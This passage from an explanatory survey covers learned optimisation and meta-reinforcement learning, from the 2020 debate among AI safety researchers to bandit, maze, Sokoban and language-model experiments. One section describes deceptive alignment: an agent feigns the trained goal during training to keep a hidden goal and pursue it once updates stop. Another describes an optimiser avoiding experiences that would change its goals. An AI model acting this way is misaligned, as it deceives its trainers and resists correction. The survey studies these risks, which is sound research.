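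Hubinger agreed with Shah, saying that Botvinick's result was not evidence about the network's internal structure and so was not really evidence of learned optimisation as his own paper defined it. A disagreement remained about how to describe a policy that adapts, and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, used an example about weather to show why it is hard to settle. A system that forecasts rain may learn that wet days come in pairs, or that more rain becomes likelier the longer a wet spell lasts. In the second case, its forecasts improve with each wet day it sees, even though its weights are fixed. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the system has to adapt to so many of them that it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, but there is no clear point at which it acquires a second learner.

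Participants in the exchange distinguished locating a task (recognising which familiar problem is at hand) from learning a task (acquiring an ability that training didn't supply). Shah and Demski both saw no sharp boundary between the two. Still, an agent that only locates tasks should adapt quickly to another slot machine from the same family but fail on one with unfamiliar rules, while an agent with a more general procedure should improve on both. A safety case that relies on a system lacking some ability is weaker if the system can acquire abilities while it runs.

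### Whether weight updates could do the same work

Hubinger expected learning inside the policy for a different reason. The training algorithm can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it, so if choosing a good action requires learning something first, the policy must do that learning itself. He made this more exact using an operation X, such as working out which of two tasks is running. If every reasonably fast procedure that comes close to the best policy has to carry out X, then a network that comes close to the best policy must carry out X too, because gradient descent cannot do it for the network before each action.

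One critic objected that a training algorithm need not wait until the end of an episode, because it can update the weights after every step. The critic took learning to mean a lasting change, which affects only later steps, and gradient descent could already have made the same change by then. The timing argument would then apply only to what the network computes within a single step, which the critic was reluctant to call learning.

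Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample. To continue a passage well, a model has to infer what the writer is trying to do from the text so far before producing the next word. The critic accepted that this is learning in the everyday sense, but not that it requires an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. Hubinger said that his argument had never depended on one particular meaning of "learning".

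This part of the exchange was largely a dispute about words. Both men agreed that a weight update comes too late to affect the action that prompted it, and that a policy has to respond to what it has just observed. The timing argument shows that the policy must do some computation of its own, but not that this computation involves search or a represented objective.

The critic's alternative explanation is easier to test. He suggested that gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of what happens within an episode. On the slot machine, a recurrent network can switch levers after a single loss, while REINFORCE only changes a probability slightly, and its small steps are not guaranteed to lead efficiently to the right behaviour.

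This explanation predicts that a recurrent network trained across many bandits will still learn to adapt in its activations if the training algorithm updates the weights after every pull. A simple version of the timing argument, in which the policy learns only because the updates arrive after the episode, predicts that frequent updates would remove much of the need for this adaptation. The critic expected the inner learning to survive. He also thought that MAML might arrange a memoryless network's weights so that gradient steps track the evidence well, and he proposed testing this on bandits. If he is right, where learning happens depends partly on whether the designers make it easier to store what is learned in the activations or in the weights.

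### Systems that search and systems that control

The disagreement over search led back to a distinction Demski had drawn in *Selection vs Control*, a response to the framework of Hubinger and colleagues. A selection process constructs candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best, and only its final output counts. A control process has one run, and everything it does along the way has consequences. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course but cannot try many flights and pick one.

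A bandit is a control problem by this standard, because the agent actually receives the payoff from each pull. The standard does not depend on what happens inside the agent. A thermostat controls temperature by correcting departures from a target. A chess program also has to control a single game, but it examines many possible moves before making each one. The definition of a learned optimiser includes the chess program but not the thermostat. It also excludes plants, which Demski regarded as very complicated thermostats that reach demanding goals without any apparent representation of a target.

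Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks. On the two-arm machine, the network that pulls the risky arm until it pays 0 is a controller that doesn't search. The network that calculates a value for each arm and picks the higher one arguably does search, though only through two options. The two networks make identical choices, so this difference seems unlikely to matter much. More generally, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning. It also describes a continuum from brute-force search to memorised strategies.

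Vlad Mikulik, who helped create the framework and co-wrote the 2019 paper, came to put less weight on how the optimisation happens. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommends a later account of the ideas partly because it plays down this mechanism.

The mechanism still affects what we should predict when conditions change. If someone blocks the usual route through a building, an agent that compares routes can find another at once, provided its model of the building is right. An agent with a stored response for each location may keep walking into the obstacle. Extra time to compute before acting should usually help the first agent and should make no difference to the second. But an agent with a rich enough set of stored responses might also handle the detour, so a single success doesn't show which mechanism an agent uses.

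The question matters most for a danger that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent runs five episodes on a small grid, and training can change it only after each of the first two. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, an update makes A its goal from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of those episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

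An agent that works this out must represent its own training, expect the updates to end and compare plans that span several episodes. Demski suggested that a controller without search might be severely misaligned but would not plan a betrayal in this way. He added that researchers did not understand learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this. The objection that equally effective systems are equally concerning still holds, but the distinction gives a reason to doubt that a given controller would be equally effective in this situation, which may be unlike anything in its training.

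### When a person writes the search

A system can pursue goals nobody chose even if programmers wrote its entire search procedure. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, described a two-layer design called a steered optimiser. Programmers write the inner layer, which learns a model of the world, makes plans and acts. An outer layer monitors it as it runs and sends it signals, in the simplest case rewards. The inner layer learns what tends to produce those rewards and adopts it as a goal.

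The goal has to come from experience because the concepts it needs do not exist at the start. If the inner layer builds its model of the world from scratch, its source code contains no concept of a paperclip, so a programmer can't write in the goal of making paperclips. The system must run until it has formed the concept, and then the outer layer can try to attach value to it.

| | Learned optimiser | Steered optimiser |
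|---|---|---|
| Where the search procedure comes from | Training finds it | Programmers write it |
| What the outer process changes | The network's weights, and with them the algorithm | The goals of an algorithm that is already running |
| Episodes needed, in Byrnes's estimate | Probably millions | Perhaps one very long one, or several |
| Where the goal comes from | Training finds it | The system forms it from the signals it receives |

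Byrnes thought future systems with general intelligence were at least as likely to follow this pattern as the other. His main reason was that an outer search can make very few updates if it has to wait for each candidate to learn about the world from scratch, much as evolution takes decades to evaluate one human being. He also believed that people could write the learning and planning algorithm themselves sooner than a blind search would find it. In 2020 he knew of no system built this way, and his argument that one is feasible depends heavily on his interpretation of how the brain works.

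We should expect the two patterns to fail in different ways. A steered optimiser can notice which experiences would change its goals and avoid them, as a person might refuse to try a drug for fear that addiction would give them a goal that conflicts with their present ones. A learned optimiser whose goal stays fixed while it runs has no such reason to avoid an experience, although it may have reason to avoid a weight update. Byrnes's case also shows that whether the search is learned is a separate question from whether the goal is learned, though the phrase "learned optimiser" conflates them. We can tell from a steered optimiser's source code whether its search is learned, but not whether its goal is.

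### Whether one maze is many tasks

The remaining argument is about how often ordinary training meets the conditions for an inner learner. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists four conditions. The agent must observe information about its reward and about its own past actions, have a lasting memory, and train on a distribution of tasks. Conjecture argues that nearly all interesting training meets these conditions. Even an agent without internal memory can sometimes use its surroundings as memory, by leaving things where it will see them later.

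Conjecture makes the surprising claim that an agent trained in a single, unchanging maze can still face many tasks. If its policy is stochastic, the agent sometimes turns left and sometimes right at the same junction, so it reaches a given square by different routes on different runs, with different contents in its memory. It has to get from that square to the exit whatever route it took, and Conjecture counts each of these histories as a separate task. A random starting position has the same effect. Conjecture concedes that the argument is "somewhat pedantic" and takes it as a sign that the boundary between learning and merely adapting is blurred.

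The argument shows that "trained on a distribution of tasks" is too loose a condition to separate RL² from ordinary reinforcement learning, but not that the agent has anything to learn. If the agent can see its position in the maze, the best move from each square is the same whichever route it took, so a fixed list with one move per square is optimal. If it cannot see its position, it needs memory only to keep track of where it is. Learning would become worthwhile if, for instance, a door stayed locked throughout some runs and open throughout others.

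Someone could test whether an agent's policy learns by freezing the weights and moving the agent to a maze with different walls. If the walls never varied in training, a stochastic policy gives no reason to expect the agent to improve over repeated attempts. Training across thousands of mazes does give a reason to expect improvement. Both agents may fit Conjecture's description of RL², but we can't predict from the description alone which one will adapt.

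Conjecture treats planning as a separate question and considers it the more dangerous possibility. Its strongest argument that planning will emerge starts from a formula by Ortega and colleagues. Like their formula for Bayesian prediction, it is a weighted sum, but over the best action in each possible task instead of the next observation. A network could approximate the sum by imagining a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each and weighting the answers by how likely the tasks are, which resembles planning. Conjecture acknowledges that the network might instead learn shortcuts that estimate the whole sum at once.

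The formula is also flawed as a description of agents trained on reward, because it averages the actions that would be best if the agent already knew the task. This amounts to Thompson sampling and leaves out the value of exploring. The policy that earns the most over ten pulls of the two-arm machine tries the risky arm straight away. An agent could make that choice by planning, but it could also make it by following the one-line rule.

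## Experiments with small networks trained across many tasks

Even when mathematics shows that the best policy has to be a learner, only experiments can show whether training finds one. In 2016, two groups ran the experiments that most later work builds on. Researchers have since repeated the design in much larger environments and examined the internals of some of the trained networks to see how they work.

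### The frozen-weights test

The design has five steps:

1. Researchers define a family of related tasks and draw one at random.
2. A network with memory works on that task for one lifetime. At each step it receives its last action and the reward that followed, along with any observation.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward of a lifetime.
4. The researchers wipe the network's activations, draw another task and repeat, often many thousands of times.
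5. They switch off the weight updates and test the network on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues traced the idea to Hochreiter and others, who in 2001 trained recurrent networks in a similar way but gave them the correct answer after each step. With reinforcement learning, the only feedback is the amount of reward, so the network also has to explore. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the incentive to explore is implicit in the total reward.

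In the fifth step, anything the agent learns about the new task must be stored in its activations. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else. Performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks. The network's improvement therefore depended on feedback about its own choices, and a fixed routine that happened to earn more reward late in a lifetime could not explain it.

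### Slot machines

Wang and colleagues began with the two-armed machine whose payout probabilities change between lifetimes. They trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 machines and tested it on 300 new ones, for 100 pulls each. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm. If the arms pay out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret.

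The learning procedure that the network acquired in training had lower regret than both Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard method that favours arms it has tried less often. It had higher regret than the Gittins index strategy, which is optimal for this problem.

Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls and gave average total rewards over 1,000 machines. Three of their nine settings show the pattern:

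| Machine | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could slightly beat the Gittins strategy in short runs because that strategy is optimal for endless play with discounting, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. On the largest machine, the network scored about 25 points below the strategy. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the strategy's choices, and it did as well as the strategy itself. The network could therefore represent a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found. In practice, the mathematical results' assumption about memory held, but their assumption about optimisation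 failed.

One experiment used a machine with eleven arms to test whether a network would give up reward for information. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5. The agent had five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm yields 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others yields 1.4. But an agent that starts with the eleventh arm can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55, whereas one that tries the ordinary arms in turn until it finds the good one averages 11.

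Wang and colleagues found that their network learned to pull the informative arm once and then go straight to the best-paying one. Thompson sampling never did this, even with the correct prior, because it acts as if one of the possible versions of the machine were the true one, and the informative arm doesn't pay best in any of them.

The network could also adjust how fast it learned. In another experiment, payout probabilities drifted slowly in some lifetimes and jumped often in others, and the network had to infer which kind it was in. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to its choices and found a higher learning rate in the lifetimes with frequent jumps. The network had lower regret than the same rule with the best single learning rate. Its weights were identical in both kinds of lifetime, so the difference came from how strongly its activations responded to each new result.

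### Tasks where actions change the situation

Pulling a slot machine's arm changes what the agent knows but not the machine itself. The next experiments used tasks in which actions also change the state of the environment.

One task came from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two actions. The first usually leads to room X and occasionally to room Y, and the second does the opposite. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which room is better changes between lifetimes. Suppose the agent takes the first action, unusually ends up in Y, and receives a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions would choose the first action again, but one that looks ahead would switch to the second because it is more likely to lead to Y.

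Wang and colleagues' network switched. This look-ahead result featured in the 2020 dispute over learned optimisers, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the network wasn't really looking ahead, because the odds of reaching each room never varied.

Another task adapted Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. The agent saw two unfamiliar photographs and had to turn towards one. The same photograph earned a reward throughout a lifetime, whichever side it appeared on, and the other earned a penalty. The test used photographs that the network had never seen. Successful networks guessed on the first choice and were right on every later one. Their weights held the rule that one photograph is good and stays good, since they could not have held responses to photographs that were new to the network.

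Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in a maze it saw from the inside, with two episodes in each maze. They trained it on 1,000 small mazes and tested it on 1,000 others. Successful trips averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second trip was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

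Duan and colleagues also generated random environments with ten states and five actions, where both the rewards and the effects of actions were unknown. Over ten episodes the network earned a total reward of 156.2, ahead of 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. They thought that ten episodes were too few to estimate the whole environment, so an agent would earn more reward by stopping exploration sooner than the standard algorithms do. Over a hundred episodes the network earned 1,913.7, behind the best algorithm's 1,973.9. Longer lifetimes made the outer loop's problem harder.

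These figures come from successful training, and training often went less well. In the photograph task, 43% of runs reached top performance with the better of two network designs, and 26% did with the other. Wang and colleagues averaged their bandit figures over the best five of 100 settings, which they picked using one half of the test machines and scored on the other half. Duan and colleagues reported their best maze run and noted that results varied greatly with the initial weights. A particular training run may therefore fail to produce a learner.

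### Learning what causes what

The maze agent had to remember one location. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a network the more structured task of learning which of several quantities influence which others.

Two things can vary together without one causing the other. Suppose warm weather raises ice-cream sales and lowers coat sales. If ice-cream sales are unusually low, the weather is probably cold and coats are probably selling well. But if the council closes the ice-cream stands, ice-cream sales are low for a reason unrelated to coats. Someone who knows only the correlations would predict high coat sales in both cases.

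In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, each lifetime had its own network of five linked quantities, one of which was always hidden. The agent had four steps to gather information. The experimenters then forced one quantity to −5, told the agent which, and asked it to pick a quantity. Its reward was the value of the quantity it picked. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the forced quantity earned 0 on average. Of the 59,049 possible networks, they kept 408 for testing, including every relabelled version of each. They averaged the results over eight trained agents.

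The agents differed in what they could do during the four steps.

- One agent could choose a quantity and see a case in which it happened to be high, but could not force anything. It still earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone. It gained only when the forced quantity had a cause among the others, which is where forcing a value and observing it have different implications.
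- A second agent could force values itself. Overall it did only slightly better than the first (p = 0.06), but it was clearly ahead when the hidden quantity influenced both the forced quantity and others. Observation alone cannot separate cause from correlation in such cases.
- A third agent faced a question about what would have happened on its last information step if the experimenters had forced a different quantity. The random disturbances stayed the same, so it could use what it had just seen. It did better than the second agent only when several quantities tied for highest on average and the disturbances decided between them.

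In all three settings, agents that chose what to examine did better than agents that examined quantities at random.

The most persuasive evidence is that the agents gained only in the cases where causal reasoning makes a difference. A general improvement in skill would have raised scores everywhere. During training, the final question of every lifetime rewarded the agents according to the effects of a forced value, so the outer loop had many chances to build in how forcing works. In the inner loop, the agents inferred which links were present in the current lifetime, without discovering the idea of causation itself from four observations.

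### The same design at scale

Few of these tasks lasted more than a few hundred steps, and each family was narrow. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, applied the design to a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) sees the world in first person. Each task has rules about how objects interact. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA receives a description of its goal, but some of the rules are hidden, so it has to experiment to discover how to reach the goal.

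For memory, AdA uses a transformer, a type of network that can refer directly to many earlier moments. In training, it had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The team then tested it with fixed weights on 1,000 new tasks, and its score rose with further episodes on more than 80% of them. On 30 other, hand-designed tasks, AdA's median score improved over successive episodes at least as steeply as that of human players, although the players complained of lag.

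In one of these tasks, some pairs of objects combine usefully and wrong pairs disappear. AdA tried different pairs in the early episodes. Once it found the right pair, it repeated that choice more and more efficiently, and by the eighth episode it scored nearly as well as a copy the team had fine-tuned on the test tasks. The team calls the early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". The recordings fit that description, but also fit an agent that tries pairs in a learned order and stops when one succeeds.

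Adaptation depended on more than a varied set of tasks. The team compared versions of the agent and found that one with a plain recurrent network, the kind used in the 2016 experiments, did not adapt in this world. Choosing training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than choosing them at random. A large network did worse than a small one when trained from scratch, but better when it first learned from a small trained network. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million. Each comparison used a single training run, but the team had seen little variation between runs.

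*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) gave other researchers a simplified grid version of such worlds and included a recurrent agent of the 2016 type. After a trillion steps of training, the agent was still below the best achievable score on one of the hardest benchmarks. Conjecture may be right that nearly all interesting training meets the conditions for a learned learner, but meeting them evidently doesn't guarantee that the learner will be good.

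### Away from the training tasks

A new maze of the usual size is a new task from a familiar family. Several of these experiments also changed the family itself:

| Agent | Change at test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-machine agent trained on linked arms, whose payout probabilities add up to 1 | Arms independent of each other | Worse than an agent trained on independent arms |
| Slot-machine agent trained on linked arms paying 0.25 and 0.75 | Linked arms paying 0.4 and 0.6, which are harder to tell apart | About as good as an agent trained on the harder machines |
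| Slot-machine agent trained on linked arms paying 0.4 and 0.6 | Linked arms with other payouts | Relatively poor |
| Maze agent trained on small mazes | Larger mazes | Second trip no longer than the first in 71.4% of mazes, compared with 91.7% in small ones |
| Maze agent trained on two episodes per maze | Five episodes in small mazes | Trips of 43 to 44 steps in later episodes, slightly longer than in the second |
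| AdA trained on up to six episodes per task | More episodes | Improvement up to about 13 episodes, then none |

The agents usually kept some ability to adapt, but lost part of the benefit. The first row shows why. If the two payout probabilities always add up to 1 in training, a loss on one arm is good evidence for the other, and an agent that relies on this learns quickly. On a machine whose arms pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, the same assumption would make the agent keep switching arms after losses.

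AdA kept improving for longer, over lifetimes of more than half an hour, after the team trained it on up to 24 episodes per task and lengthened its memory. Lengthening the memory without lengthening the training lifetimes did not help. AdA could also use demonstrations, although it had seen none in training. When a trained teacher controlled its body for the first episode, AdA did better afterwards than without the demonstration, though not as well as the teacher. However, it failed a task that human players could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This situation was extremely rare in its training world.

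These results are hard to classify as either recognising a familiar task or learning a new one. The maze agent's search procedure carried over imperfectly to bigger mazes. AdA's way of experimenting worked when the rules about objects were new, but not when an object had to be used in an unfamiliar way.

An agent may also fail to notice that it is in an unfamiliar situation. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in such situations as if it knew the odds, because its prior covers only the training tasks. People tend to become more cautious when they realise they don't know the odds. In the paper's simple decision experiments, agents trained with a modified procedure did respond to not knowing the odds, so networks that learn with fixed weights need not have this problem.

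### Reading the internal state

To find out how such networks adapt, Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of trained networks with the calculations of a Bayes-optimal agent. They trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed bandit, all simple enough for the researchers to compute the best solution. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agent. Their behaviour differed between runs early in training, then converged.

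For the internal comparison, Mikulik and colleagues used a test from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if every internal state of B can be matched to a state of A, so that the states remain matched as both machines run and the outputs are the same. They trained a separate small network to find the best match in each direction.

Matching the trained network's states to those of the Bayes-optimal agent worked very well. On a coin-tossing task, this means the network's activations reveal how many heads and tails it has seen. Matching the optimal agent's states to the network's often worked less well, probably because the network also stored the order of the tosses, which training does not penalise.

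In a control on the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched those of the optimal agent about as well as the states of trained networks did. A large recurrent network with random weights maps almost every history to its own pattern of activations, so a flexible matching procedure can recover the history from the pattern and compute the counts from it. The trained networks differed in that their outputs were also right. Finding information in a network shows that it is available there, but not that the network uses it, and Mikulik and colleagues did not alter the internal counts to see whether the choices changed.

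### A learning rule that can be read from the weights

In a very simple network, researchers can identify the learning algorithm itself. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied policy evaluation, in which the agent's policy is fixed and the network estimates the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward that will follow from it. The network's input is a record of states and rewards from an unfamiliar environment.

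The classic method for this is temporal-difference learning. It makes each estimate more consistent with the next one. If x(s) is a list of numbers describing state s and the estimated value is v̂(s) = w·x(s), the update after moving from s to s′ with reward R is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\big(R+\gamma\,\hat v(s')-\hat v(s)\big)\,x(s)$$

Suppose the current estimate for a state is 2, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 3 and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 3.7, which is 1.7 higher than the current estimate. If the step size α is 0.1 and the state's description has a 1 in that state's entry and 0 everywhere else, the estimate rises to 2.17. Ordinary temporal-difference learning stores w in a program's memory or in a network's weights, and changes it as data come in.

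Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that a transformer with a simplified form of attention can do the same calculation with its weights fixed. Each layer carries out one round of updates using all the transitions in the input. The error of a 15-layer network of this kind, averaged over 300 random environments, fell as its input got longer.

That proof concerns weights worked out by hand. More surprisingly, training led to weights of the same form. Training rewarded only accurate estimates across many random environments, and the network could have implemented other methods, but it consistently arrived at temporal-difference learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also proved that, in a one-layer network, once training reaches weights of this form, further updates keep them in that form, but they did not prove that training must reach it.

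This is the clearest case of a learned learning algorithm in these experiments, because its steps can be read off the weights. It is also limited, because the network estimates values but never chooses an action, so it doesn't have to explore. The outer loop was itself temporal-difference learning, so the learned procedure resembled the algorithm that trained it, whereas in the 2016 experiments the two could behave quite differently. The network also doesn't compare possible plans, so although it learns, it is not a learned optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

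### Changing a plan inside the network

The reverse case is a network that plans in a task with nothing hidden to learn. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board. Its designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game, only a recurrent network that does three rounds of computation before each move.

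Such agents were already known to play better when given extra time to compute, as one would expect from an agent that compares routes. But a complicated set of stored responses might produce the same effect, so Bush and colleagues wanted stronger evidence. They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them, and they looked for evidence of each step.

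They first guessed how the network might represent a plan. For each square, it might record whether a box will later be pushed off that square and in which direction, and how the agent will next enter the square. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the activations. Each probe was given the activations for a single square and had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could do little computation itself. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than identical probes given only the board. This control addresses much of the difficulty that the untrained networks posed for Mikulik and colleagues, because the activations held the information in a simple, readable form that the input lacked.

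Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues could follow a path as it took shape. In some puzzles the agent extended a path forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and it often worked on several paths at once. In one example, the network first represented a short route that could not work and then replaced it with a longer one that could. Replacing a bad route before acting on it is evidence of evaluation, though Bush and colleagues describe this part of their work as qualitative.

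Finally, the researchers changed the activations that represented the plan, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out the plan they had chosen. If the probes had only picked up a by-product of the agent's decisions, changing them should have had no such effect. The agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time appeared at the same stage of training as the plans.

This comes much closer to a learned optimiser than anything a bandit experiment could show. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a network that builds candidate plans, revises them and acts on the result. It does not settle the general question, for two reasons. First, the network is a single agent in one game, and its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, which may make plans easier both to learn and to find. Second, a learned optimiser must, by definition, also represent an objective and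 use it to score its options. Bush and colleagues located the plans, but a network could produce a plan that leads every box to a target either by representing the goal of filling the targets or by having learned which kinds of path to extend and which to abandon.

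## Experiments with language models that learn from their own attempts

The networks in the 2016 experiments started from random weights, so if one of them could learn new tasks after training, reinforcement learning had given it that ability. This inference doesn't hold for language models, because they are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Pretraining already gives them in-context learning, which means that after reading a few examples of an unfamiliar task, they can often do the next one. They may therefore pass a frozen-weights test before any reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier point that to continue a passage well, a model has to infer what the writer is trying to do.

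Reinforcement learning after pretraining might create a learning procedure that the model lacked, or strengthen one that it used only occasionally. It might also select a strategy that happens to suit the training tasks, which the model then reuses on every new task while learning little. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to know what the model could do before reinforcement learning, and what it would have gained from ordinary training with one attempt per task.

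### Learning signals that come from pretraining

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked for reinforcement learning computations inside Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again and received a reward. Its input text recorded all earlier choices and rewards. Over 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, the model earned more than chance and often found the best route. A version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance, so not every pretrained model has this ability.

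Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action from temporal-difference errors, fitted the larger model's choices better than a rule that counts only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When they switched it off, the model played worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make the model play less like a Q-learner.

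This intervention, which Mikulik and colleagues had not performed on their bandit networks, is good evidence that Llama uses the signal. It doesn't show that Llama wants reward. Similar error signals appeared when the model was predicting a sequence that contained no rewards, so it may use them for prediction in general.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies small sets of neurons that encode expected value and others that encode errors in that expectation. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) shows that language models improve their answers when their input includes earlier answers with numerical scores. In one model, some attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) focused on high-scoring answers and others on low-scoring ones.

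Pretrained models are much weaker at deciding what to try. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on slot machines with five arms, using 64 new machines for each update and allowing 50 pulls on each machine. A program tracked each arm's pulls and average payout and put them in the model's input, so the model only had to decide how to use them. After training, the models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including on runs six times as long and on machines with other kinds of payout.

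Training improved the models' average scores, but the trained models were more likely than the pretrained ones to stop exploring early and never return to the best arm. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for copying UCB's choices, it often earned more reward than UCB by exploring less.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens them

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning often measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent tries. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, pass@1 should rise while pass@k stays roughly level for large k. If it adds abilities, pass@k should rise for large k too.

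*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this test to a model with 14 billion weights and concludes that training only sharpens. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. But the test used 30 problems, so the model solved just one fewer, 19 instead of 20, at pass@64.

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for agents trained to answer questions that require gathering knowledge. Of the prompts that the original model had left unsolved, 37.2% became partly solved after training, while only 6.4% of solved prompts regressed. The paper treats this as direct evidence of new ability. That claim is too strong, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 0.53 probability of failing 64 times in a row, so an "unsolved" problem may be one that the model rarely solves.

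*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that later training cannot bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply. It cites the strong reasoning produced by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, which suggests that the ability was already there. That inference is reasonable for this ability, but it doesn't establish a general limit, because reinforcement learning taught the 2016 networks to learn without any pretraining.

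Anqi Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute can't be settled until we know what the starting model can already do. If the model ever produces a complete solution within the number of tries available in training, reinforcement learning can amplify that solution. If it doesn't, we need to test whether it can perform the component skills separately. A model that has these skills but can't combine them needs different help from one that lacks them. This argument fits the policy gradient, which has nothing to strengthen when every attempt earns zero reward.

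A pretrained model can already, to some degree, read an error message, note what went wrong and try something else. Training might therefore mostly teach it to combine these skills. Pass@k can't measure this, because its k tries are independent. Testing it requires giving the model successive tries at one task and letting it read what happened in the earlier ones.

### Three attempts with written reflection between them

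*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced LaMer, which trains a language model in this way. The model gets up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting position. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The reflection and the record of earlier moves go into its input, and its weights stay fixed until the last attempt ends.

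The main change is in how training assigns credit. Number the attempts from 0 to N − 1, and let g be the ordinary return from step t onward within attempt n. Training strengthens each action according to

$$G^{(n)}_t=g^{(n)}_t+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g^{(m)}_0$$

The sum adds the returns of later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for the next attempt and by a further 0.6 for each one after that. A success is worth 10 points. Leaving aside discounting within an attempt, moves in a failed first attempt receive 6 points if the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does. In standard training they would receive nothing. The next attempt's reward is also used to train the reflection.

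An example shows how this favours exploration. Suppose a success is worth 10 points and the model makes a second attempt only if the first fails. A direct approach succeeds 40% of the time on each attempt. An exploratory approach succeeds only 20% of the time on the first attempt, but the model learns enough from it to succeed 80% of the time on the second. If training counts only the first attempt, the direct approach is better, by 4 points to 2. If training also counts the second attempt, with a discount factor of 0.6, exploring is worth 2 + 0.6 × 6.4 = 5.84 points and the direct approach 4 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 5.44. Exploring is better whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

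Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, here with two boxes. In MineSweeper, the player must open every safe cell on a board with three hidden mines. Webshop is a simulated online shop where the model must buy a product that fits a description. For each task in a training batch, LaMer used eight runs of three attempts and the standard methods used 24 separate attempts, so both learned from the same number of attempts. GiGPO was the best of the standard methods. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

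| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| GiGPO, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, within three attempts, with memory of earlier ones | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
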